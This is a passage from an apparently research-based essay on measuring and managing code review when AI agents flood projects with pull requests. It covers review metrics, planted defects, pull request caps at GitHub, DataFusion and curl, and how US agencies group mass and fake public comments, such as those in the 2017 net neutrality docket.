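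Some public projects appear to make this distinction. Among those that merge pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (reorganisations of code that should not change what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers take this as a sign that maintainers choose which reviews to skip by how risky the change looks. But a change to a test can look harmless and still weaken the test, which can let a later defect through.

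Measured review coverage can be too high or too low. It is too high if a dashboard counts bots as reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records, and a chart of pull requests with "any review" would have risen while human coverage fell. Coverage is too low when people review changes without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of nearly 34,000 agent pull requests in popular repositories, but notes that maintainers may have inspected some of them without commenting. Reviews inside conversations with agents also go unrecorded. Treude and Baltes mention Delta, a tool that the makers of the code editor Zed have built for this way of working.

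Comments are an equally rough measure of depth. By the usual definition, a review that says only "nice work" is substantive, while forty minutes of checking that finds nothing wrong is a silent approval. AI may have further weakened the link between comments and depth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 200 people how they review AI-written pull requests. Twelve described giving shorter or less educational feedback when the code looked like unedited AI output. One had stopped writing long explanations for such code, presumably because there was nobody to teach. But 125 described deeper checks, such as running the code themselves or testing unusual inputs. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Still, reviewers could be leaving fewer comments while checking more carefully.

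The number of review comments is a more useful measure when nobody has a reason to raise it. If a company sets a target for comments, reviewers will write enough to meet it, even if they don't find more problems.

### Time per changed line

The time reviewers spend looking at a change is closer to what a manager wants to know. When Meta (2022) set out to shorten the time that changes wait for review, it worried that pressure for speed would encourage people to approve changes without reading them, so it also began tracking the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, which it called "Eyeball Time". If waiting time falls and Eyeball Time doesn't, the process has probably improved, but if both fall, reviewers may just be approving changes with less scrutiny.

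Dividing review time by the number of changed lines accounts for growth in the size of changes. In the invented organisation, review time would fall from 18 seconds a line to less than two if reviewers tried to look at every change. At He and colleagues' company, the median change grew by about three-quarters, so spending the same time on each change would have meant much less time per line.

Measuring review time per line by how long a change is open on screen includes time the reviewer spends on the phone and misses time spent downloading the code and trying it out. A reviewer can also look at a line for a long time without understanding it. Some lines need less attention than others, and a 5,000-line file generated by a program may deserve ten seconds in total. It's best to compare changes of a similar kind and size over time and to use the median, so that a few huge files don't lower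 the figure too much. The time between first review and merge is no substitute, because it consists mostly of waiting.

### Tracing escaped defects to their reviews

An escaped defect is one that passes review and is found only after the merge. When a team fixes one, it can look up which change introduced it and how that change was reviewed. Over a year, the team can calculate the number of escaped defects per 1,000 changes separately for changes with no human review, silent approval, and review with comments. If the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company were harmless, silently approved changes should not produce more escaped defects than similar changes that reviewers discussed.

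Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, did the first part of this work on a large scale to build a test for AI reviewers. They started from bug fixes linked to a written report of the problem. For each fix, they took the lines it changed or deleted, used the project's history to find the pull request that had last touched most of them, and blamed that pull request for the bug. This often blames the wrong pull request. For example, one that only tidied up a faulty line can be blamed for a bug that was already there. When Yang and colleagues had an AI model check 1,168 of these matches, it kept only 736. The method also can't trace a bug caused by a missing line if the fix only adds code, because such a fix changes no existing line.

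Comparing defect rates between review routes is only fair if the changes sent through each route are similar. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. That difference may reflect the value of review or the habits of people who skip it. The bias would go the other way in a company that reliably sends its most dangerous changes to reviewers, because those changes could have the most escaped defects even if the reviews were good.

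Tracing can also produce a rough detection rate, the defects caught in review divided by all known defects. In Yang and colleagues' open-source data, developers had found about half of the bugs before the merge and half afterwards. This suggests a detection rate of around 50%, but the true rate is probably lower because the total leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The latest months tend to look best because their bugs have had the least time to surface. A team that wants to compare this spring with last spring should therefore count post-merge defects only if they were found within, say, six months of the merge.

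### Blind second reviews

To learn about defects that nobody has reported, a team can have a second person review a sample of changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments or decision. Comparing the two reviews shows defects the first reviewer missed, and the capture-recapture formula from wildlife biology can estimate how many defects both missed.

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, they conclude that the first catch was about half of all the fish. Reviewers can do the same with defects. Let *n₁* be the number the first reviewer finds, *n₂* the number the second finds, and *m* the number found by both. The estimated total is

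N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two people separately review the same set of changes. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If she finds 60% of defects in general, her 12 are 60% of the total, so the total is 20. Together the two found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

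With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had shared 4 defects instead of 6, the estimated total would be 30, and with 8 it would be 15. Someone also has to decide whether each comment describes a defect at all, and whether two differently worded comments describe the same one.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the two reviewers miss defects independently. Suppose the changes contain another 10 defects that appear only when an old billing system sends its monthly data, and neither reviewer has heard of that system. They would still find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, and the formula would still estimate a total of 20. The real total would be 30, and they would have missed 14 rather than 4.

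The estimate also comes out too low, though to a lesser degree, when some defects are harder than others for both reviewers. If the first reviewer has probability *p* of finding a given defect and the second has probability *q*, the expected overlap is the true total multiplied by the average of *p* × *q* across defects. When both probabilities are high for easy defects and low for hard ones, this average exceeds the average of *p* times the average of *q*. The overlap *m* is then larger than independent reviewers would produce. Because the estimate divides by *m*, it understates the total and makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

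Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on documents whose defects were already known. The documents described what a piece of software should do, and professionals at a NASA centre had inspected them. One was a 17-page description of a cash machine with 29 defects. The researchers ran each version on every possible combination of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. With four or five, the better versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically wrong by 5 to 16%. Few teams can spare four reviewers for one change, and because the estimates tend to be low, a two-person estimate is best read as a minimum. A team that repeats the exercise every few months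 can learn more from the trend than from any single result.

Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should help, as should showing each of them the files in a different order, since Fregnan and colleagues' participants overlooked one bug more often when it was in the last file. But two people searching for rare targets may miss the same ones for reasons unrelated to background. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

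Second reviews are also expensive. In the invented organisation, 100 a month would take 75 hours, a tenth of its reviewing capacity. Chosen at random, those 100 changes would contain a harmful one only about once every five months. So second reviews can show whether people still catch ordinary mistakes, but they would take years to measure detection of the rare defects that cause incidents. (Random checks of changes that nobody reviewed serve a different purpose, which is to find out how much harm is in them.)

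### Planted defects

A team can get around this rarity by adding defects on purpose. Someone puts a known defect into a realistic change, sends it to a reviewer in the normal way and blocks the merge until the result is known. The share of these defects that reviewers find is an estimate of their detection rate.

If they find 11 of 20, the estimate is 55%. How far this can be off by chance follows from the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples. With *p* = 0.55, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

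[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which gives a range from 34% to 74%. The true rate could be about one in three or about three in four. If reviewers found only 8 of 20 the next quarter, the range would be 22% to 61%, and the team could not tell whether they had become worse or had bad luck. Finding 55 of 100 would narrow the range to between 45% and 64%. A small team can get there by adding up results over a year, as long as it plants similar defects throughout.

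The rate covers only changes that someone reviews, so an organisation that reviews one change in ten can have a high rate and still miss most problems.

The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Harlan Mills at IBM proposed adding artificial defects to programs before testing them and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real defects remained. If testers find 11 of 20 planted defects and also 22 real ones, those 22 should be about 55% of the real defects, which implies a total of about 40, with 18 still to find. Briand and colleagues report the main objection, from a later book by Musa and others, that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the testers found less than 55% of the real defects, and more than 18 remain. Teams can reduce the problem by planting defects that their own reviewers once missed, although a reviewer who remembers the incident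 may recognise them.

Reviewers who know that a test is under way will also do better than usual. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two planted security flaws. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those asked simply to review the code. A company that announces a week of security tests will therefore learn only how well its reviewers do during that week. It would be fairer to tell reviewers that planted defects may appear at any time, and then plant a few throughout the year.

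Even then, planting defects may change how people review. Airports have long used a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately afterwards that the weapon was fake, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such fakes also help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T that was present in only 10% of the pictures. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra pictures that always contained one, and false alarms stayed rare. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the extra pictures. Code reviewers who often see planted encryption flaws may therefore become good at spotting those, and their score will be a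 poor measure of how well they find mistakes in refund rules. The organisation needs to plant many kinds of defect and change them regularly.

Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared planted targets with independent double reading in two small laboratory experiments modelled on breast screening. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good as before at telling images with targets from those without. In code review, more false alarms would mean more objections for authors to answer. Planting far fewer defects should have a weaker effect. But of the 1,000 changes that the invented organisation can review thoroughly each month, only two on average would otherwise contain a harmful defect, so even 20 planted defects would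 be a noticeable increase.

A team also has to start planting defects and doing second reviews before the volume of changes rises if it wants to detect a decline in review quality. The company in the study by He and colleagues can still trace escaped defects back to reviews from 2024 and sort its old coverage figures by risk, because it has the records. But it cannot find out how many planted defects its reviewers would have caught when they had half as many pull requests.

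## Limiting what reaches the reviewers

The hypothetical organisation receives ten times as many changes as it can review thoroughly. It could accept fewer changes for review, or require authors to do more of the checking before they request a review. Open-source projects have tried both, because strangers can send them pull requests and many of their reviewers are volunteers.

### Caps on open submissions

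In June 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that limits how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open in a project at once. It applies to people without write access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly. Someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able to manage the limit for all their projects in one place (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

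GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains the reasoning behind these limits. When opening a pull request takes seconds, a finished change and a rough draft look the same in the queue. A low limit makes contributors decide which changes are worth a reviewer's time, and pull requests from their AI agents count toward the same limit. GitHub quotes maintainers of three projects who like the limit, one of whom says it has made his team want to review pull requests again, but it gives no figures on the noise before and after.

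A cap limits how many changes are open, not how many arrive in a month. Little's law connects the two. If *N* people can each have *K* changes open, at most *NK* are open at any moment, so the arrival rate can't stay above

λ = NK / W

where *W* is again the average time a change stays open. Suppose 100 developers produce the invented organisation's 10,000 changes, 100 each per month, and each can have three open. Then at most 300 are open. If reviewers complete 1,000 thorough reviews a month, a change stays open for up to 0.3 months, or about nine days, and each developer gets ten changes reviewed. The other 90 never reach a reviewer.

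If developers choose their ten without regard to risk and reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they see, one harmful change gets merged each month on average. If the organisation also merged the 9,000 unreviewed changes, the average would be 19. Under the cap, customers go without those 9,000 changes, nearly all of them harmless. Many may have been hardly worth making, and the developers who wrote them can probably best judge which.

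The cap doesn't make reviews careful. If reviewers spend 4.5 minutes on each change, places free up ten times as fast and all 10,000 changes can get through under the same cap. Developers can also avoid the cap by putting ten fixes into one pull request, so it works better with a limit on pull request size. GitHub's setting wouldn't help most companies, because their developers usually have write access. A company needs its own rule, such as Meta's caps on automated changes.

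### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) is a maintainer's account of how the project responded. Lamb had always tried to give every contributor a proper review, because opening a pull request took enough work to show that the person cared about the project. With AI, opening one no longer showed that the person cared. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had opened more than 500.

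The project set a limit of three open pull requests, not counting drafts, for each contributor without write access. It added a rule that AI agents should open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers became quicker to close those without it. They also used a script to identify prolific authors who were probably putting little effort into each change. If such an author ignored review comments or replied with clearly unedited agent output, maintainers were much more willing to close the pull request.

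Automated tests had become a second bottleneck. DataFusion used to run them for every contributor on the Apache Software Foundation's computing allowance, and on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The project moved these tests to contributors' own copies of the code, which use the contributors' allowances, and the time to run tests in the main project fell back to minutes. This is the only new rule for which Lamb reports a clear comparison of before and after.

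Lamb also began reviewing pull requests that others had already approved, and asked for changes far more often. One pull request started with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests. After several rounds of changes, the merged version had 191 and made the new behaviour easy to see. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need six hours for the first version and just under one for the last. But those rounds also took reviewing time, and the author could have done much of the work before asking for a review.

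In another case, several people sent patches for subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each patch handled one special case and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and are now working on a general design. A cap on each contributor's patches would not have prevented this, because the patches came from different people.

The number of open pull requests was still rising when Lamb wrote in December. It might have risen faster without the new rules, but there is no similar project without them to compare it with. A cap per person can't hold down the total if the number of people keeps growing. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and 167 accounts with three open pull requests each would be enough for a backlog of 500.

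### What authors must do first

Under stricter rules, the developer who fixes the tax on gift cards has more to do before a colleague looks at her change. She reads all of it herself, as a reviewer would. She adds a test that buys a gift card and checks the tax, and shows that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new. If it passed on both, it would not be evidence that the fix works. If the change is over the size limit, she splits it. She also takes responsibility for the change, so she must be able to explain it and must repair it if it breaks after the merge. If she leaves a reviewer's questions unanswered for, say, two weeks, the team closes the pull request, and she can reopen it when she has time.

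In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) found developers online describing how authors review their own changes before peer review and how some reviewers refuse to look at more than 500 lines at a time. The research on review size doesn't support any particular threshold, and 500 lines would still take two and a half hours to review at a careful pace. A limit at least stops one author from taking up a colleague's whole day, but it can do harm if it separates pieces of code that make sense only together.

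Careful self-review takes a lot of time. If each of the 100 developers spent 45 minutes checking each of her 100 monthly changes, she would need 75 hours a month, about half her working time. Together they would spend 7,500 hours, as much as thorough review of every change would require. The rule would therefore slow production as well as improve it, and that may be its purpose. It might also remove a lot of defects, as slow self-review did for Kemerer and Paulk's developers. However, those developers had written the programs themselves, and an author who misunderstood the task will probably miss the same mistake when rereading.

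In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft what had become harder and what helped. They interviewed 24 people, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a change. They received 2,590 usable responses, from 9% of those invited, and asked only some respondents each question.

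Nearly half of respondents (47%) said that at least half of the time, they came across a change that was too large. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 60% said this happened more often and 13% less often. About a third (35%) said that at least half of the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 47% said this had become more common while 19% said less common. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%.

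The answers about authors were more mixed. Of the respondents, 49% more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% met them less often. Yet 47% said descriptions lacking necessary context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. AI can write a good description of a change the author doesn't understand, so requiring a description will filter out less than it used to.

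Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies from a list that did not include the use of AI reviewers:

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent of the change and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
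| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The change must be ready first, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Blocking changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |

Size limits rank low partly because only 18% of people had used or seen one. The 11% who chose them are about six in ten of that group. Self-review could include running an AI reviewer on one's own change.

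Newman and colleagues warn that these ratings do not show that the remedies work. Reviewers have reason to like any rule that hands work back to authors, even if it doesn't reduce the number of defects that get through. A change that its author has tidied is also more pleasant to review, which could make reviewers feel more effective without finding more defects. One way to measure the effect, which no one in the study tried, would be to introduce self-review in a randomly chosen half of a company's teams and compare the two halves on how many planted defects reviewers find and how many real ones escape.

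### What low-quality submissions look like

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied the submissions that such rules are meant to stop. They searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels included "slop", the common insult for careless AI output, or a similar term. After removing false matches, they found 1,786 such pull requests up to July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to a peak of 342 in May, and was 335 in July. Only 76 of the repositories had any, and two accounted for 42% of the total. The true number is certainly higher, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them.

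The median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files, so a 500-line limit would have let it through. A cap of three pull requests per author would have done little more, because the typical author had opened only one flagged pull request across all the repositories, although one had opened 52. Two-thirds of the pull requests were linked to an issue (a bug report or feature request), so requiring such a link would not have stopped most of them either.

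Projects merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected ones that maintainers had already condemned. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours, and the median pull request received a single comment. Rejecting one probably took minutes, but maintainers are worn down by the number of them and by the search for good changes among them.

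The largest group, 439 pull requests, had no stated reason for being flagged or closed, though three-quarters of them were in the two most affected repositories. A program could check some of the stated reasons: 42 pull requests did not build, and maintainers or bots turned away 77 because they lacked evidence that the author had verified the change. Many other reasons could not be checked this way. Maintainers saw no value in 92 changes, thought 122 made no sense, and rejected 117 simply because they looked AI-generated.

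### Newcomers

Filters can become unfair to that last group, because judging the sender is quicker than judging the change, and a newcomer has no record to judge. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) gives priority to people who use the software, previous contributors, changes that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. GitHub plans to let contributors bypass its limits automatically on similar grounds, such as account age or an earlier merged pull request. In one of the projects that Raskin and colleagues examined, a bot flags authors partly for having a new account, which many genuine newcomers have.

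Lamb admits that newcomers need a record to get attention and attention to build a record, but trusts that motivated ones will find a way. He also points out that the old policy was unfair to established contributors, who often waited weeks for him while he gave priority to newcomers. Some newcomers may already be losing out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Stricter filters or worse submissions could explain this.

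The usual reply is that projects can set requirements for the change instead of the person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 people with code review experience, suggests that many reviewers would prefer this. Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 67% wanted it to pass its tests, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. When asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, 81% to evidence of testing, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile.

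Some respondents wanted the evidence that authors must provide to depend on the type of change. One would require anyone who changes a database to show how the database will run the new query, how large the tables are and how to undo the change. A beginner can meet this rule on their first day, and an author whose change is rejected knows what is missing. The researchers argue that fairness depends on giving rejected authors a way to fix and resubmit their changes, and does not require treating every submission the same.

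People may describe themselves as fairer than they are, though. Only 13% of the respondents said they would close a suspected drive-by pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, whereas the maintainers in the previous study often did roughly that. Overloaded projects may also be harsher than the average reviewer would like. Checkable rules also require newcomers to learn a project's conventions and set up its tests before anyone helps them. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, warn that rules against low-quality AI submissions may hinder legitimate contributors, and leave the size of that effect to future research.

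A low cap on open pull requests is probably the gentlest of these measures for newcomers, who rarely need more than one open at a time. A careless sender can also easily work within it. As GitHub acknowledges, a limit in one repository doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories.

The stronger objection to checkable rules is that agents are getting better at meeting them. An agent can write the test, produce the screenshot and answer the reviewer politely. If every submission passes, maintainers will be tempted to go back to judging submissions by who sent them.

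### When the submissions are good

The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has already reached this point with reports of security flaws. In September 2025 its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Stenberg, curl's founder. The project paid rewards for valid reports, and according to The Stack these rewards had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000.

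Then AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist began to pour in. LWN, a free software news site, describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said the rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

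Invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring, Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI also became better at finding real bugs at about the same time. Accurate reports have replaced the invented ones in much larger numbers. During one week in October, about ten arrived every day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, according to his weekly report, *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). There he also announced that curl had cut its cap on open pull requests to two per contributor, whether or not they use AI.

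Each vulnerability report takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, adds that better reports take longer. Nobody can dismiss those at a glance. The curl project cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses to list a real one in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

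Since 26 October the curl project has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. These make up more than 90% of reports. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this will not reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. However, attackers can read about a flaw before the fix is ready.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 of them in a single email. Curl had asked to take part. The results appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

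| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

One of the 45 findings was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 were real problems, so a filter for accuracy would have let nearly all of the findings through. Few of these problems were likely to affect anyone, because AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. Curl has responded by raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and may leave the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

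The invented organisation would be in a similar position if its 10,000 changes were all small, tested and well explained. Its reviewers might need less time for each change, but they would still have to decide which ones mattered. Some of curl's reports, at least, are duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code.

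## Grouping repeated submissions: how agencies handle mass comments

If forty people report the same flaw in curl, its maintainers have to investigate it only once, provided they recognize that the reports are duplicates. US agencies also have to recognize duplicates when a campaign sends them 100,000 copies of a letter. They have coped fairly well, partly because the law requires them to answer arguments, not count votes.

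### One answer to many letters

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice-and-comment rulemaking, requires a federal agency to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments and to publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts also require the agency, if someone challenges the rule, to show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. Roughly, an issue is significant if it could give the agency a reason to change the rule. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains what the courts have added. It comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises the others on procedure.

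Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One reply is therefore enough under the Act for the 10,000 letters about filter installers.

Many commenters believe that the number of comments on each side matters. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS, attached a statement to its recommendations warning against the idea that rulemaking is a "plebiscite". ACUS itself expressly left open what weight, if any, the numbers deserve. Some regulatory questions are partly about values, such as how much expense and inconvenience people will accept for cleaner air, and an official might reasonably want to know how many people object. A survey of randomly chosen people would measure this better than a docket, which includes only people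 who chose to comment or were persuaded to by a campaign.

### From letters to arguments

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. By May it had received about 122,200 comments, of which about 120,500 were mass mailings, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Cadmus. Reading every comment at five minutes each would take one person more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. Reading only the 1,700 or so that weren't mass mailings would take about 140 hours, although some comments are far too long to read in five minutes.

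To get from the first number to the second, an agency starts by converting all the comments to one format. Otherwise a letter that one person uploads as a document and another types into a web form would look like two different letters. Software then removes exact copies and looks for near-copies, such as a form letter to which the sender has added a sentence.

One common method breaks each letter into every run of five consecutive words and measures how many runs two letters share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in the two letters, their similarity is

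J = (number of runs in both *A* and *B*) / (number of runs in *A* or *B* or both)

A 200-word form letter has 196 such runs. If someone adds 40 words at the end, the new letter has 236, including all of the original 196, so the similarity is 196/236, or 0.83. If someone instead changes one word in the middle, five runs change and the similarity is 191/201, or 0.95. Two letters that people wrote separately usually score close to zero. A program that groups all letters scoring above 0.8 would group both variations with the original and leave out the independent letters.

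Staff can then read one letter from each group, plus whatever individual senders added. The additions matter because a sender might use those 40 words to report that the only installer in the county has a three-year waiting list. ACUS therefore recommends software that helps agencies find unique content in comments, as well as software that removes duplicates.

Next, staff split each letter into its separate arguments. One letter may object to the deadline, the cost and the toxicology, and the EPA gives each subject its own code. A form letter's complaint about the deadline is then grouped with the same complaint from a utility's 300-page submission, and a specialist drafts one reply to both. Software teams do something similar when they approve a mechanical change once instead of file by file, such as renaming a function everywhere.

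How much work grouping saves depends on how many submissions are repeated. Mass mailings made up almost 99% of the PFAS comments, but if half of the 10,000 changes in the invented organisation duplicated other changes, grouping would still leave 5,000, five times what its reviewers can check thoroughly.

### The net neutrality docket

The largest test of this approach came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC, which has its own comment system, received more than 22 million comments. Marcum and Paine count 19.8 million published comments in all 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, the website that most agencies use.

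New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. More than 8.5 million of the fakes supported the repeal and over 9.3 million opposed it. The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* summarises the findings of her investigation.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for the 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the coalition hired six marketing companies that were supposed to persuade people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead submitted comments under names they had already collected or bought, and one copied personal details stolen in a data breach. Internal documents quoted by Fortune (2021) show that the campaign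 was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. James found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

On the other side, a 19-year-old college student submitted most of the 9.3 million comments using software that made up names. He presumably spent very little. One person could therefore flood a docket before language models existed, though the comments would look alike.

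The FCC did not remove the 18 million fakes from the 22 million comments before it voted for repeal in December 2017. Its order said that it had concentrated on comments about the legal and policy questions and had not relied on those that merely expressed support or opposition. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the FCC, one of them public safety. A handful of commenters, including Santa Clara County in California, had warned that providers might slow traffic that emergency services depend on, and the court found that the FCC had not properly addressed this danger.

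Most of the damage was outside the courtroom. Nobody could use the docket to judge what the public thought, because about four-fifths of its 22 million comments were fake and the fakes were split almost equally between the two sides. Personal letters were buried among them. Real people found their names attached to opinions they had not expressed. May, who had filed comments in these proceedings for 15 years, wrote that the volume often overwhelmed the FCC and that both sides had been escalating since the previous round in 2014 and 2015.

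### What the Administrative Conference recommended

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for ACUS by Steven Balla and six other scholars, separates three problems that were mixed together in the net neutrality docket. A mass comment campaign may be honest, with thousands of real people signing the same letter. Software may write comments for someone who admits to using it. And a comment may carry the name of a person who never sent it, whether a human or software wrote the text. The report found that agencies struggle to tell computer-written comments from others.

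The Conference adopted its recommendations in June 2021. The official notice, ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), states that they are not binding. For mass comments, the Conference suggests that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs regulations.gov, provide a shared tool for finding duplicates. Agencies may invite campaigns to send one comment with many signatures, and may post one copy of a letter to represent all identical ones. Any total they publish should still include the copies, and they should explain how people can check that their own comment arrived.

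Agencies are advised to label computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible, and to use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting. People whose names have been misused should be able to have the comment anonymised or removed.

The Conference did not tell agencies to discard the content of such comments. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows to be falsely attributed, the Conference says it should post an anonymous version and disclose this in the final rule. That makes sense, because a fact about filter installers can be true whoever submits it. But the agency believed in the three-year waiting list partly because a utility manager reported it from experience, so if she never wrote the letter, someone at the agency has to call the installers to check.

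Grouping deals with the work a mass campaign creates, but the campaign may still have little effect on the rule. *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), an earlier study by Balla and three colleagues, found the EPA less responsive to mass campaigns than to detailed technical comments. The content of the letters may explain much of this. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals, unlike organised interest groups, tended to submit mass comments with little new or specific information. Campaigns also often ask an agency to abandon a rule or make it much stricter, which is harder to grant than a six-month extension. So the EPA finding doesn't show that agencies overlook good points because they arrive in bulk.

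### When every letter is worded differently

A campaign can now use a language model to word every comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a model that is very weak by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. People he then surveyed did no better than chance at telling these comments from human ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done, and it withdrew the comments.

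Comparing runs of five words can't group letters that make the same argument in different words. If a campaign words each of its 20,000 letters differently, the software leaves 20,000 groups of one, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says in a blog post that the tools many agencies have bought detect only similar text and miss the same argument in other words. AWS has a commercial interest in this claim, but the limitation follows from how text matching works.

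The alternative is to group comments by meaning. A language model can convert each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

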